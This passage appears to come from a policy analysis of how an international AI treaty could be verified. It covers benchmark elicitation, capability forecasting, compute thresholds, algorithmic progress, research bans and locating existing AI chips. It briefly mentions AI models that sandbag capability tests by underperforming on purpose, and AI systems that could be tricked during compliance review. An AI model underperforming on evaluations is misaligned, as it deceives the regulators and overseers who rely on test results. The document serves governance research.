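OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on the test setup. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI's staff reviewed its play and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew long. They turned on one setting that kept the reasoning and another that summarised old moves instead of deleting them. The score rose to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar jump for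 Astra in its own tests. A treaty that exempted every existing model scoring below 25 percent would have exempted Sol based on its original score, even though changing two settings raised it well above that limit.

More computation at the time of use can have a similar effect. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at maximum effort. More effort doesn't always raise the score (Astra scored 35.2 percent with reasoning set to "none"), but someone who owns enough chips can usually get a better result from an old model. AISI thinks that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guiding it could all improve on the Zero Energy results, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

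Further training can raise a model's maximum capability again, as it did for some of the honest models in the sandbagging contest. So a test of an existing model gives a lower bound on what people will eventually get it to do. The bound is more useful for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer controls the settings and can be required to retest the model after each change. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can improve it without telling the developer or the Verifier.

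### Future models can only be forecast

An agreement that limits the capabilities of future models covers models that nobody can test yet. To prevent a forbidden model from being built, the parties need to forecast its capabilities.

One kind of forecast works well. During pre-training, developers track the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. As compute grows, the loss tends to follow a smooth curve:

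L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a developer finds the constants a, b and c by training small models. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth as much compute (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). It also predicted how often the model would solve a subset of programming problems. But GPT-4 reversed the trend on a task where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones.

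A treaty is unlikely to ban models for having a low loss, because negotiators care about hacking or weapons research, and a fall in loss doesn't clearly show how much a model has improved at either. The curve also describes pre-training, whereas many recent gains in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. And a Verifier using the method would need the results of the developer's small runs, which are trade secrets.

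Outsiders usually extend a trend in test scores instead. METR's January figures show time horizons doubling every 131 days if the trend starts in 2023 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Over a year, the slower trend would make horizons about 7 times as long and the faster one about 17 times. Equal gains in horizon also might not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 26 models on 228 tasks and finds that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models passed through that easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the trend may overstate some of their early progress.

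In 2026, forecasts of AI test results were mostly too low. Ajeya Cotra of METR published predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence on 14 January, and a month later she wrote that those for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". AISI kept raising its forecasts of cyber ability during the year, but the models still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. METR's staff hadn't expected AI to speed up research at Anthropic substantially, Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They then estimated that the company's recent progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty.

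In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks forecasters have made the opposite mistake. He compares extrapolated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and concludes that the extrapolations greatly overstate the length of real research tasks a model can finish. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

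Both complaints could be right. Models have improved on tests faster than forecasters expected, but high scores have translated into less skill at messy work than some people assumed. The second point offers rule drafters little reassurance, because some of the tasks they fear resemble tests. Breaking into a network, for example, has a clear goal, and the attacker knows at once whether it worked.

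Governments can use forecasts this imprecise to judge roughly when to be ready, but not to decide whether a particular training run may go ahead. This is one reason drafters turn to training compute, which a developer can estimate before the run begins. Another option is to test partly trained copies during the run, which replaces one long forecast with several short ones.

### Rules that tolerate poor measurements

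A rule doesn't always need a precise measurement. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it put the model's time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, but still concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. An uncertainty of a few hours doesn't matter for a danger that starts at horizons of weeks.

An agreement could build in such a margin by requiring the upper end of the confidence interval to stay below the limit. Any uncertainty would then count against the developer, who would have a reason to help improve the test. But the rule would also stop some harmless models. GPT-5.6 Sol would fail almost any limit, because its interval extends to 11,400 hours when the cheating attempts are discarded. METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on test scores that OpenAI had supplied. A Verifier couldn't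 rely on the Prover's own scores in the same way.

Repeated testing makes results depend less on luck. If a model succeeds at some attack once in every 20 tries on average, 12 attempts have only a 46 percent chance of producing even one success. A model that fails 12 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 22 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. At $168 a run, a Verifier could afford hundreds of attempts, which would lower that limit to around 1 percent if all of them failed. But an attacker could also afford hundreds of attempts, and needs to succeed only once. Extra attempts also don't help against a model that sandbags every time.

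Tests are most convincing when a model passes. A model can't solve Zero Energy 12 times out of 12 by accident, and a sandbagging model wouldn't have solved it at all. AISI's result is therefore strong evidence of ability, even to someone who distrusts AISI's methods and OpenAI's motives, provided they can rerun the test. However, the simulated network had no human defenders, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A rule could still require stronger safeguards for any model that can solve Zero Energy, and the parties would have little to argue about.

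The reverse rule, which exempts a model if it fails the test, is much weaker. It rewards developers for poor elicitation, and a model that fails once might still succeed with better software. The *Summary* from MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to advanced AI development, says that the science of evaluation is still in its early stages and that models are improving too fast for testers to keep up. It adds that testers might catch up if an agreement slowed that improvement. That seems plausible for new models, since AISI could then have used Zero Energy for more than a few months. But slower training wouldn't stop people from finding better ways to use existing models.

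A test result showing that a model has a dangerous ability should therefore remain legally valid for longer than one showing no sign of it. The model keeps that ability for as long as someone keeps its weights, so one good test could settle its status. A result showing no sign of the ability should expire after some months, and sooner if the developer changes the model or its software. If anyone can download the model, however, governments could only learn from a later test what other people may already have discovered.

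## Can training compute stand in for capability, and for how long?

Most proposals set their limits in FLOP because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A Verifier can ask a developer to estimate a run's compute, compare the estimate with the chips on site, and object before or during the run.

### The case for counting FLOP

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, gave the argument its standard form. The EU had just adopted its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler list six advantages of such thresholds:

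- More training compute lowers a model's loss, and a lower loss usually comes with more ability and so more risk.
- Compute is cheap to calculate.
- It is hard to fake. With the same methods, a smaller run gives a weaker model, whereas a developer can adjust a benchmark score without changing the model much.
- Developers can estimate it before training.
- Outsiders, such as the cloud company renting out the chips, can check it without seeing the model or its data.
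- It rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small developers. By their estimate, the chips for a 10²⁵ FLOP run cost about $7 million to rent, and those for a 10²⁶ run about $70 million.

Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted compute thresholds to serve only as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing, and test results to determine which safeguards each model needs. If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer loses some time and money. A treaty that bans every run above a threshold needs a more reliable proxy, because no later test can correct the mistake. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters chose a low number because, as they admit, nobody knows what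 scale of training becomes dangerous.

The link between compute and capability has also weakened since 2024. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total and at most 14 percent in any large model they knew of. Developers have since built "reasoning" models, which get much of their skill from reinforcement learning and write out long chains of thought before they answer. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points to a year in which models improved without much growth in training compute.

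### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, through better network designs, training methods and data. This is usually called algorithmic progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early study from OpenAI, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months.

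Language models have improved faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on how well they predict standard texts. They fitted a formula in which the loss L depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

E, A, B, α and β are constants. N_eff and D_eff are the actual values of N and D multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so a 2023 model counts as if it were larger than a 2013 model of the same size. The growth rates that best fit the data show how fast methods improved. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a roughly threefold reduction each year. Epoch AI's later recalculation,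 on updated data, gives a much wider interval for the yearly reduction, from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 64. Both estimates cover only pre-training.

Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers then tried to measure capability more broadly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They related a model's position C on that scale to its training compute F:

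C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need e^(Δb/k) times less compute for the same capability. To estimate k, the researchers needed models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and they had enough data for only three generations of Meta's Llama, a total of 12 models. The average k was 0.168 and Δb was 0.297, which gives a factor of about 6 a year. But the estimate is 4 or 5 from the first two generations of Llama and 20 from the third, and the researchers couldn't identify why. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 to 50.

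MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly developers catch up to an existing capability. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, it fits a line through the training compute and release dates of the models that reached the score with less compute than any before them. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and by a factor of about 60 in a weighted average. Individual lines ranged from a factor of 2 a year to 30,000, so the method is noisy. One pair of models from the Chinese company Alibaba makes the result easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a factor of roughly 40 a year.

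In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models trained with a lot of compute used inefficiently. Removing both left the median at 16 and lowered the average only to 44, and the critic withdrew that point. Other objections still stand, including that newer models may do better partly because their developers trained them for the tests or because test questions leaked into their training data. But the critic's own forecast implied that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model's ability would fall 13-fold over the following year.

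For an agreement that limits training, the catch-up rate seems right for any capability that already exists. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models trained on other models' outputs from their main estimate to isolate the effect of better methods. But someone trying to reproduce a frontier model under a legal limit would use every shortcut available, including training on that model's outputs. The slower estimates fit better for capabilities that nobody has reached, because there are no outputs from such a model to train on. In Epoch AI's newsletter, a researcher who worked on some of the earlier estimates puts overall progress at a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

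A limit on training compute might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, and to a better balance between model size and data. Those gains grow with scale. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, and the combined gain from both changes would exceed 20,000-fold at 10²³. If much past progress came from running known ideas at larger scales, a limit would cut off that source of further gains. However, the largest experiments used 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test better data, which Epoch AI's author suspects is behind most of the improvement.

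### What happens to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose an agreement sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and research carries on as before. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, then after t years a run at the limit will match a run of

10²⁴ × r^t FLOP

with the methods in use when the limit was set. The table applies this to 18 months. The last column gives the time until a legal run could match the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

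| Yearly fall in compute needed | A run at the limit matches, after 18 months | Limit that would hold capability steady by then | Time until a legal run matches V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 25 months |
| 6 times | 15 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.8 × 10²² FLOP | 15 months |
| 16 times | 64 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²² FLOP | 10 months |
| 60 times | 465 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 7 months |

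The bottom two rows use catch-up rates, so they apply only to abilities that some model already has. Even going by the top row, a capability that is out of reach under the limit at signing could be legal to train in about two years.

The parties could respond by lowering the limit, but they would then have to watch much smaller groups of chips. At half their top speed, about 260 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in three months. To hold capability steady after 18 months, the Verifier would have to detect groups of 50 H100s at the 3-times rate, or 18 at the 6-times rate. Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, is about a third as fast, so on paper 160 or 57 of them could do the same work. If an agreement exempted old chips because they were too slow or too scattered to matter, the Verifier might need to find them within two years, with no record of where they had gone.

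Scher and Thiergart also conclude that the amount of monitored compute has to grow over time or be large from the start. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that the search for hidden clusters will be the first check to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if that requirement fell so far that one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

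Drafters could write a schedule for lowering the threshold into the agreement to avoid renegotiating each year. But with estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, they would have little idea how fast to lower it. A schedule based on the low estimate could leave dangerous runs legal, and one based on the high estimate would soon cover work that universities do. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise a threshold, since models above it may turn out to be harmless or society may get better at coping with them. They wrote about a regulator's filter, which officials can adjust in either direction. Rival governments would probably find it harder to agree to raise a limit.

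### Computation that the limit misses

A limit on training also does not cover the computation people use to get more out of a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this computation as sometimes comparable to a small training run. In the Qwen comparison, the newer model needed a tenth of the training compute, but it wrote so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to use.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026), partly because they leave out inference. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged the purpose of thresholds, which are a first filter and don't have to catch everything. *Beyond Training* finds the literature moving towards a middle position, that training thresholds remain useful for screening but inference needs separate rules.

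How much this matters depends on how much inference a dangerous task takes. Barnett thinks that if it takes a lot, only large clusters could do it, and a Verifier might already be watching those. The MIRI analysis of catch-up progress leaves inference out because it assumes the opposite, that an attacker can usually afford it. It cites an experiment in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. If that is typical, the main obstacle for an attacker is getting a capable model at all, and a training limit restricts the right thing.

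Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because counting its compute doesn't help much. The MIRI analysis puts post-training at under 10 percent of pre-training compute for most of the models it covers, although xAI's Grok 4 used much more. Yet Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. Counting every operation would add less than a tenth to such a model's total, even though its test scores rose as if the total had grown tenfold. The EU's broader count will catch more as developers spend a larger share of their compute on this stage, but it still won't measure how much capability that compute adds.

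Distillation leaves the largest gap, because counting the compute in the student's training run leaves out the teacher's. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. As Epoch AI's analysis points out, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but it doesn't give access to levels that no large run has reached. An agreement that stopped all frontier training would therefore also stop the supply of stronger teachers, but existing teachers would remain, and their capabilities would determine the size of the gap.

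The parties could add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. Every student of a 10²⁶ FLOP model would then exceed a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, however small its own run. But the Verifier would have to know where the training text came from, and much of the public internet now contains AI-written text. Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that inspectors could run AI-text detectors on the training data, once they could prove that the data they were given was the data the developer used. The methods for proving this are not yet ready for use.

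### Restricting the research that lowers the cost

Some drafters would keep compute useful as a stand-in for capability for longer by banning research that makes AI more capable for the same compute. Barnett argues that governments would need some restriction like this to restrain AI for more than a few months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* combines its compute limit with such a ban, which also covers research that would undermine verification, such as ways to train one model across many separate sites.

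Scher's rough guess is that a credible ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of what it was, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, to a tenth of its old pace, a 6-fold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.2-fold, and the 15 months in the table would become more than 12 years. That assumption is optimistic about the ban's effect, since a small secret team would work on the most promising ideas and might use AI to do much of the work.

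Checking the ban would be difficult because some research takes little compute. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took less than the equivalent of eight H100s to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. The most valuable ideas may be easier to catch, because a secret team that found one using eight chips might still need thousands to test it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

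Scher catalogues 28 ways to check compliance. For covert projects, he has the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. He would offer informants asylum for themselves and their families, and rewards like those from the US financial regulator, the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Probably only tens of thousands of people could advance the frontier, so inspectors could also interview many of them.

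For companies that declare themselves, he favours automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets better than human inspectors could. Inspectors would have to make sure that the reviewing AI saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Another option is full-time auditors, like the US government inspectors who have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

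His cleverest proposal relies on the fact that research needs fewer chips than large training runs. Inspectors would review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods that nobody had used before the ban. A secret team could still invent such a method on a few hidden chips, but it couldn't use a large monitored cluster to train a model with it. The check would work best if hidden clusters stayed small, and it couldn't stop a country with a large one.

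Scher doesn't try to define which research to ban, and doing so may be harder than checking compliance. Reviewers would have to predict what a piece of research will lead to, which he concedes is inherently difficult. If better data has driven much of the progress, the ban would also have to cover ways of filtering text or writing practice problems, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary software work. Even if nobody discovered a new technique, developers could keep catching up by using those that are already public.

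The ban would also give governments a reason to watch scientists closely. Scher's list includes sting operations, lie detectors and software that monitors researchers' computers, though he notes that lie detectors are unproven as a screening tool. He warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Many people who would accept inspectors in data centres to enforce a compute limit might reasonably refuse a research ban, which needs inspectors in offices and possibly monitoring of private conversations.

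Automation could make most of these checks obsolete. Whistleblowers and interviews work because research needs people, and METR already credits AI with most of a recent speed-up in research at Anthropic. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own software so quickly that governance mechanisms built for a slower pace soon become inadequate. A writer for Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent the most extreme version, but gives a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year. Scher expects that once AI can do the research, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. A Verifier would then have no researchers to interview, and its confidence would depend mostly on having found the chips.

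## Must the chips that already exist be found, and can they be?

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. No public list shows where all of them are. Some proposals for an AI agreement don't include a search for them. A reasonable argument for leaving it out is that chip makers sell so much more computing power each year that the old chips will soon be a small part of the total. Inspectors could count the new ones at the handful of factories that make them.

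*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, raises this argument but rejects it on the grounds that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", whatever their share of the world's chips.

### Will new chips make the old ones irrelevant?

New chips will soon outnumber old ones. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. If the total ever sold keeps growing at 2.5 times a year, the share that dates from before the cut-off, after t years, is

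1 / 2.5^t

That comes to 40 percent after one year, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three.

Old chips also wear out, but too slowly for that alone to make finding them unnecessary. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though people disagree about how many. Most of the stock is young at any given date because sales grow so quickly. With sales growing 2.5 times a year, 60 percent of all the computing power sold to date was sold in the last twelve months. If chips last five years, at least that 60 percent would still be running four years after the cut-off. Someone with a secret cluster would also have a strong reason to keep old chips running with spare parts. To guard against this, the draft treaty counts a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and bans the sale of salvaged components.

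Suppose the Verifier missed 1 percent of the 20 million chips. Three years later there would still be 200,000 of them, less any that had failed, and 200,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours. They could do this despite making up only about 0.06 percent of the computing power ever sold. If training methods improved only threefold a year, the slowest of the rates in the last section, each surviving chip could also do the work that 27 did three years earlier.

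The share does matter for some agreements. If two countries mainly fear falling behind each other, a secret stock of chips equal to 0.06 percent of the total won't change the balance between them. An agreement meant to stop anyone from training a certain kind of model is different, because one violation could defeat its purpose. MIRI's answer is right for the treaty it proposes, but it doesn't show that every AI agreement needs a search for old chips.

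Tracking new chips would make the search for old ones much easier. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if every new chip went straight into a monitored facility, the Verifier would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. After that, the hidden stock could only shrink. Until tracking begins, every new chip adds to the stock the Verifier may later have to search for. At the current growth rate, delaying the start of tracking by one year would increase that stock from 20 million to 50 million H100-equivalents.

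### What could a hidden cluster train?

Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. If H100s run at 40 percent of their top speed, each one manages

0.4 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes about 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or 29,000 chip-days. Dividing the chip-days by the number of chips gives the length of the run in days. The table shows this length for three limits: 10²³ FLOP, where the draft treaty bans further training of old models; 10²⁴, where it bans new training runs; and 10²⁷, where two other proposals set their bans.

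| H100-equivalents | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 29 days | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 10 months |

The draft treaty would require every group of chips faster than 16 H100s to move into or stay in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they share a site, are connected by fast enough network links, or work together on a job. A second test covers memory, so that nobody can escape the rule by using slow chips with a lot of memory. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit.

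The drafters chose 16 partly because hardly any individual owns that many. A set cost about $500,000 in 2025. They also calculated that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, a wait they consider impractical. Their figure is lower than the five years in the table because they assume the chips run at 50 percent of top speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast.

The limit works less well for the draft's other ban. On the drafters' assumptions, someone with 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that escapes monitoring, could break it in about ten weeks by giving an old model 10²³ FLOP of further training. The drafters say the limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, but that would only double the time. Someone who only runs an old model on a small server, such as the four-chip AMD machine that runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash, would escape monitoring under any version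 of the limit.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, two of which ban only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Under that limit, a secret cluster of 10,000 chips would need eight years for one forbidden run, and its chips might well fail first. Only clusters of around 100,000 chips would be worth finding. Whether existing chips must be found therefore depends heavily on the training limit. Drafters can make the search easier by raising it, but this would let people train more capable models.

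### How many have researchers already traced?

*How to Catch a GPU* used Epoch AI's data to see how many chips could be traced to their owners from public information. Of 20.2 million chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents), Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Another 1.12 million were in China with no named owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI says in its *FAQ* that it has no definitive breakdown of that last group.

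Concentrated ownership makes existing chips easier to find. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, so the books of these five companies would cover most of the stock.

But the owner often isn't the user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading AI developers use, and its central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Around 16 million were running by then, so a Verifier that visited only these five developers would miss more than half.

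Knowing who bought a chip also doesn't show where it is. In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* reported that the data centres in Epoch AI's catalogue held only 15 percent of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the catalogue's coverage at 44 percent of the world's AI computing power in September, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* put it at 46 percent on 3 December. The July figure may use a different total, so the real increase in coverage could be smaller. The catalogue now lists 96 sites. The largest by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s.

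Epoch AI, a small research institute, did this mostly with public sources, and a government with legal powers should be able to do much better. The 46 percent estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Much of that uncertainty could disappear if the parties handed over real sales figures, most of which Epoch AI has to infer from company accounts and analysts' reports.

Even good records could miss many chips. The US government's plutonium records were off by 2.5 percent, and the same error in a stock of 20 million chips would be 500,000 chips. Ruling out a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, would require records accurate to one part in 20,000. No large inventory is likely to be that exact, so the Verifier has to search for hidden clusters as well as count chips.

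### Declarations, sales records and customs data

The search would start with declarations. Under the draft treaty, each party has 120 days to list its clusters above the 16-chip limit, with the location, type and number of chips, and their serial numbers where available. It must update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Declarations need no special access, but they show only what the owner chooses to report. They are mainly useful after the deadline, when an unlisted cluster is a violation in itself and inspectors who find one don't have to prove what it was doing.

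To check the declarations, officials could use sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. These records show the first buyer. A government can demand them from companies on its own territory, while foreign inspectors might see only a sample. The drafters think the records would expose even many secret government projects, since these probably bought their chips through normal channels at some point. The records don't show who ended up with the chips if the first buyer resold them or was a front company.

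Customs data can help trace smuggled chips, because the exporting and importing countries record the same shipment separately. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers send them through other countries. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. That gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, but the two customs services might also classify goods differently. The data also doesn't show who received the servers.

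MIRI's drafters think that smugglers had probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. At the drafters' price of about $31,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion Malaysian gap is equivalent to around 100,000 H100s, or fewer once the rest of each server and the smugglers' profit are included. This route would therefore account for the bottom of their range at most. The true number could be anywhere in that tenfold range, even though US officials have been trying to stop the trade.

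Many smuggled chips may be working openly in commercial data centres rather than hidden from the Chinese government, so China could declare them. However, a company that bought chips illegally has good reason not to report them. The draft treaty would let governments buy chips, or offer owners cheap electricity for moving them into monitored buildings. Those offers would probably work better if owners also got an amnesty for buying the chips illegally.

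### What satellites can see

Satellites are the only method a Verifier can use without anyone's permission. Epoch AI tells large AI data centres from warehouses and factories by looking for three things together: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Its researchers use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that, how much power its chips draw. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated 210 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit document.

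The method can go badly wrong if analysts misidentify the type of equipment. When Epoch AI's researchers mistook the coolers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, although one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as chips get hotter, but a search for existing chips would be for older ones, which run cooler.

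Its researchers also usually start with a lead from a news report, a company announcement or a building permit. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A government building a secret site wouldn't announce it or post the permits online.

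Smaller sites are harder to recognise, because their cooling equipment looks like everyone else's. *How to Catch a GPU* works through three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | On 43 percent of very large US commercial buildings, but only 3 percent of the rest |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
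| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | On 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

The smallest of the three fits in a shipping container. The largest needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and it stands out because buildings that small almost never have cooling towers.

The main test of this reasoning is a computer program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. But only four were below, with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, and one of those was a small university cluster. Missing all four is what one would expect if the program can't detect small sites at all, but it would also be unsurprising if the program detected a third of them. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true detection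 rate could be as high as 53 percent.

The result therefore supports the 10-megawatt line only weakly. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that the line rests on a single analysis and that more effort might find smaller sites. A search also depends on how often the program mistakes an ordinary building for a data centre. If it mistook one building in a thousand, scanning a million buildings would send inspectors to a thousand wrong addresses.

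Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, and from an angle, but they too see only the outside of the building. They also need permission to fly over the country, which a government with something to hide can refuse.

Satellite images can show when a building went up, which helps with a cut-off date, but not how old the chips inside are. An owner could move old chips into a new building or put new chips into an old one.

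### Power data

AI chips draw a lot of electricity at a steady rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility's records could therefore reveal a cluster in a building that looks ordinary from above. The Verifier would need the utility's cooperation, but the draft treaty suggests that governments may share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

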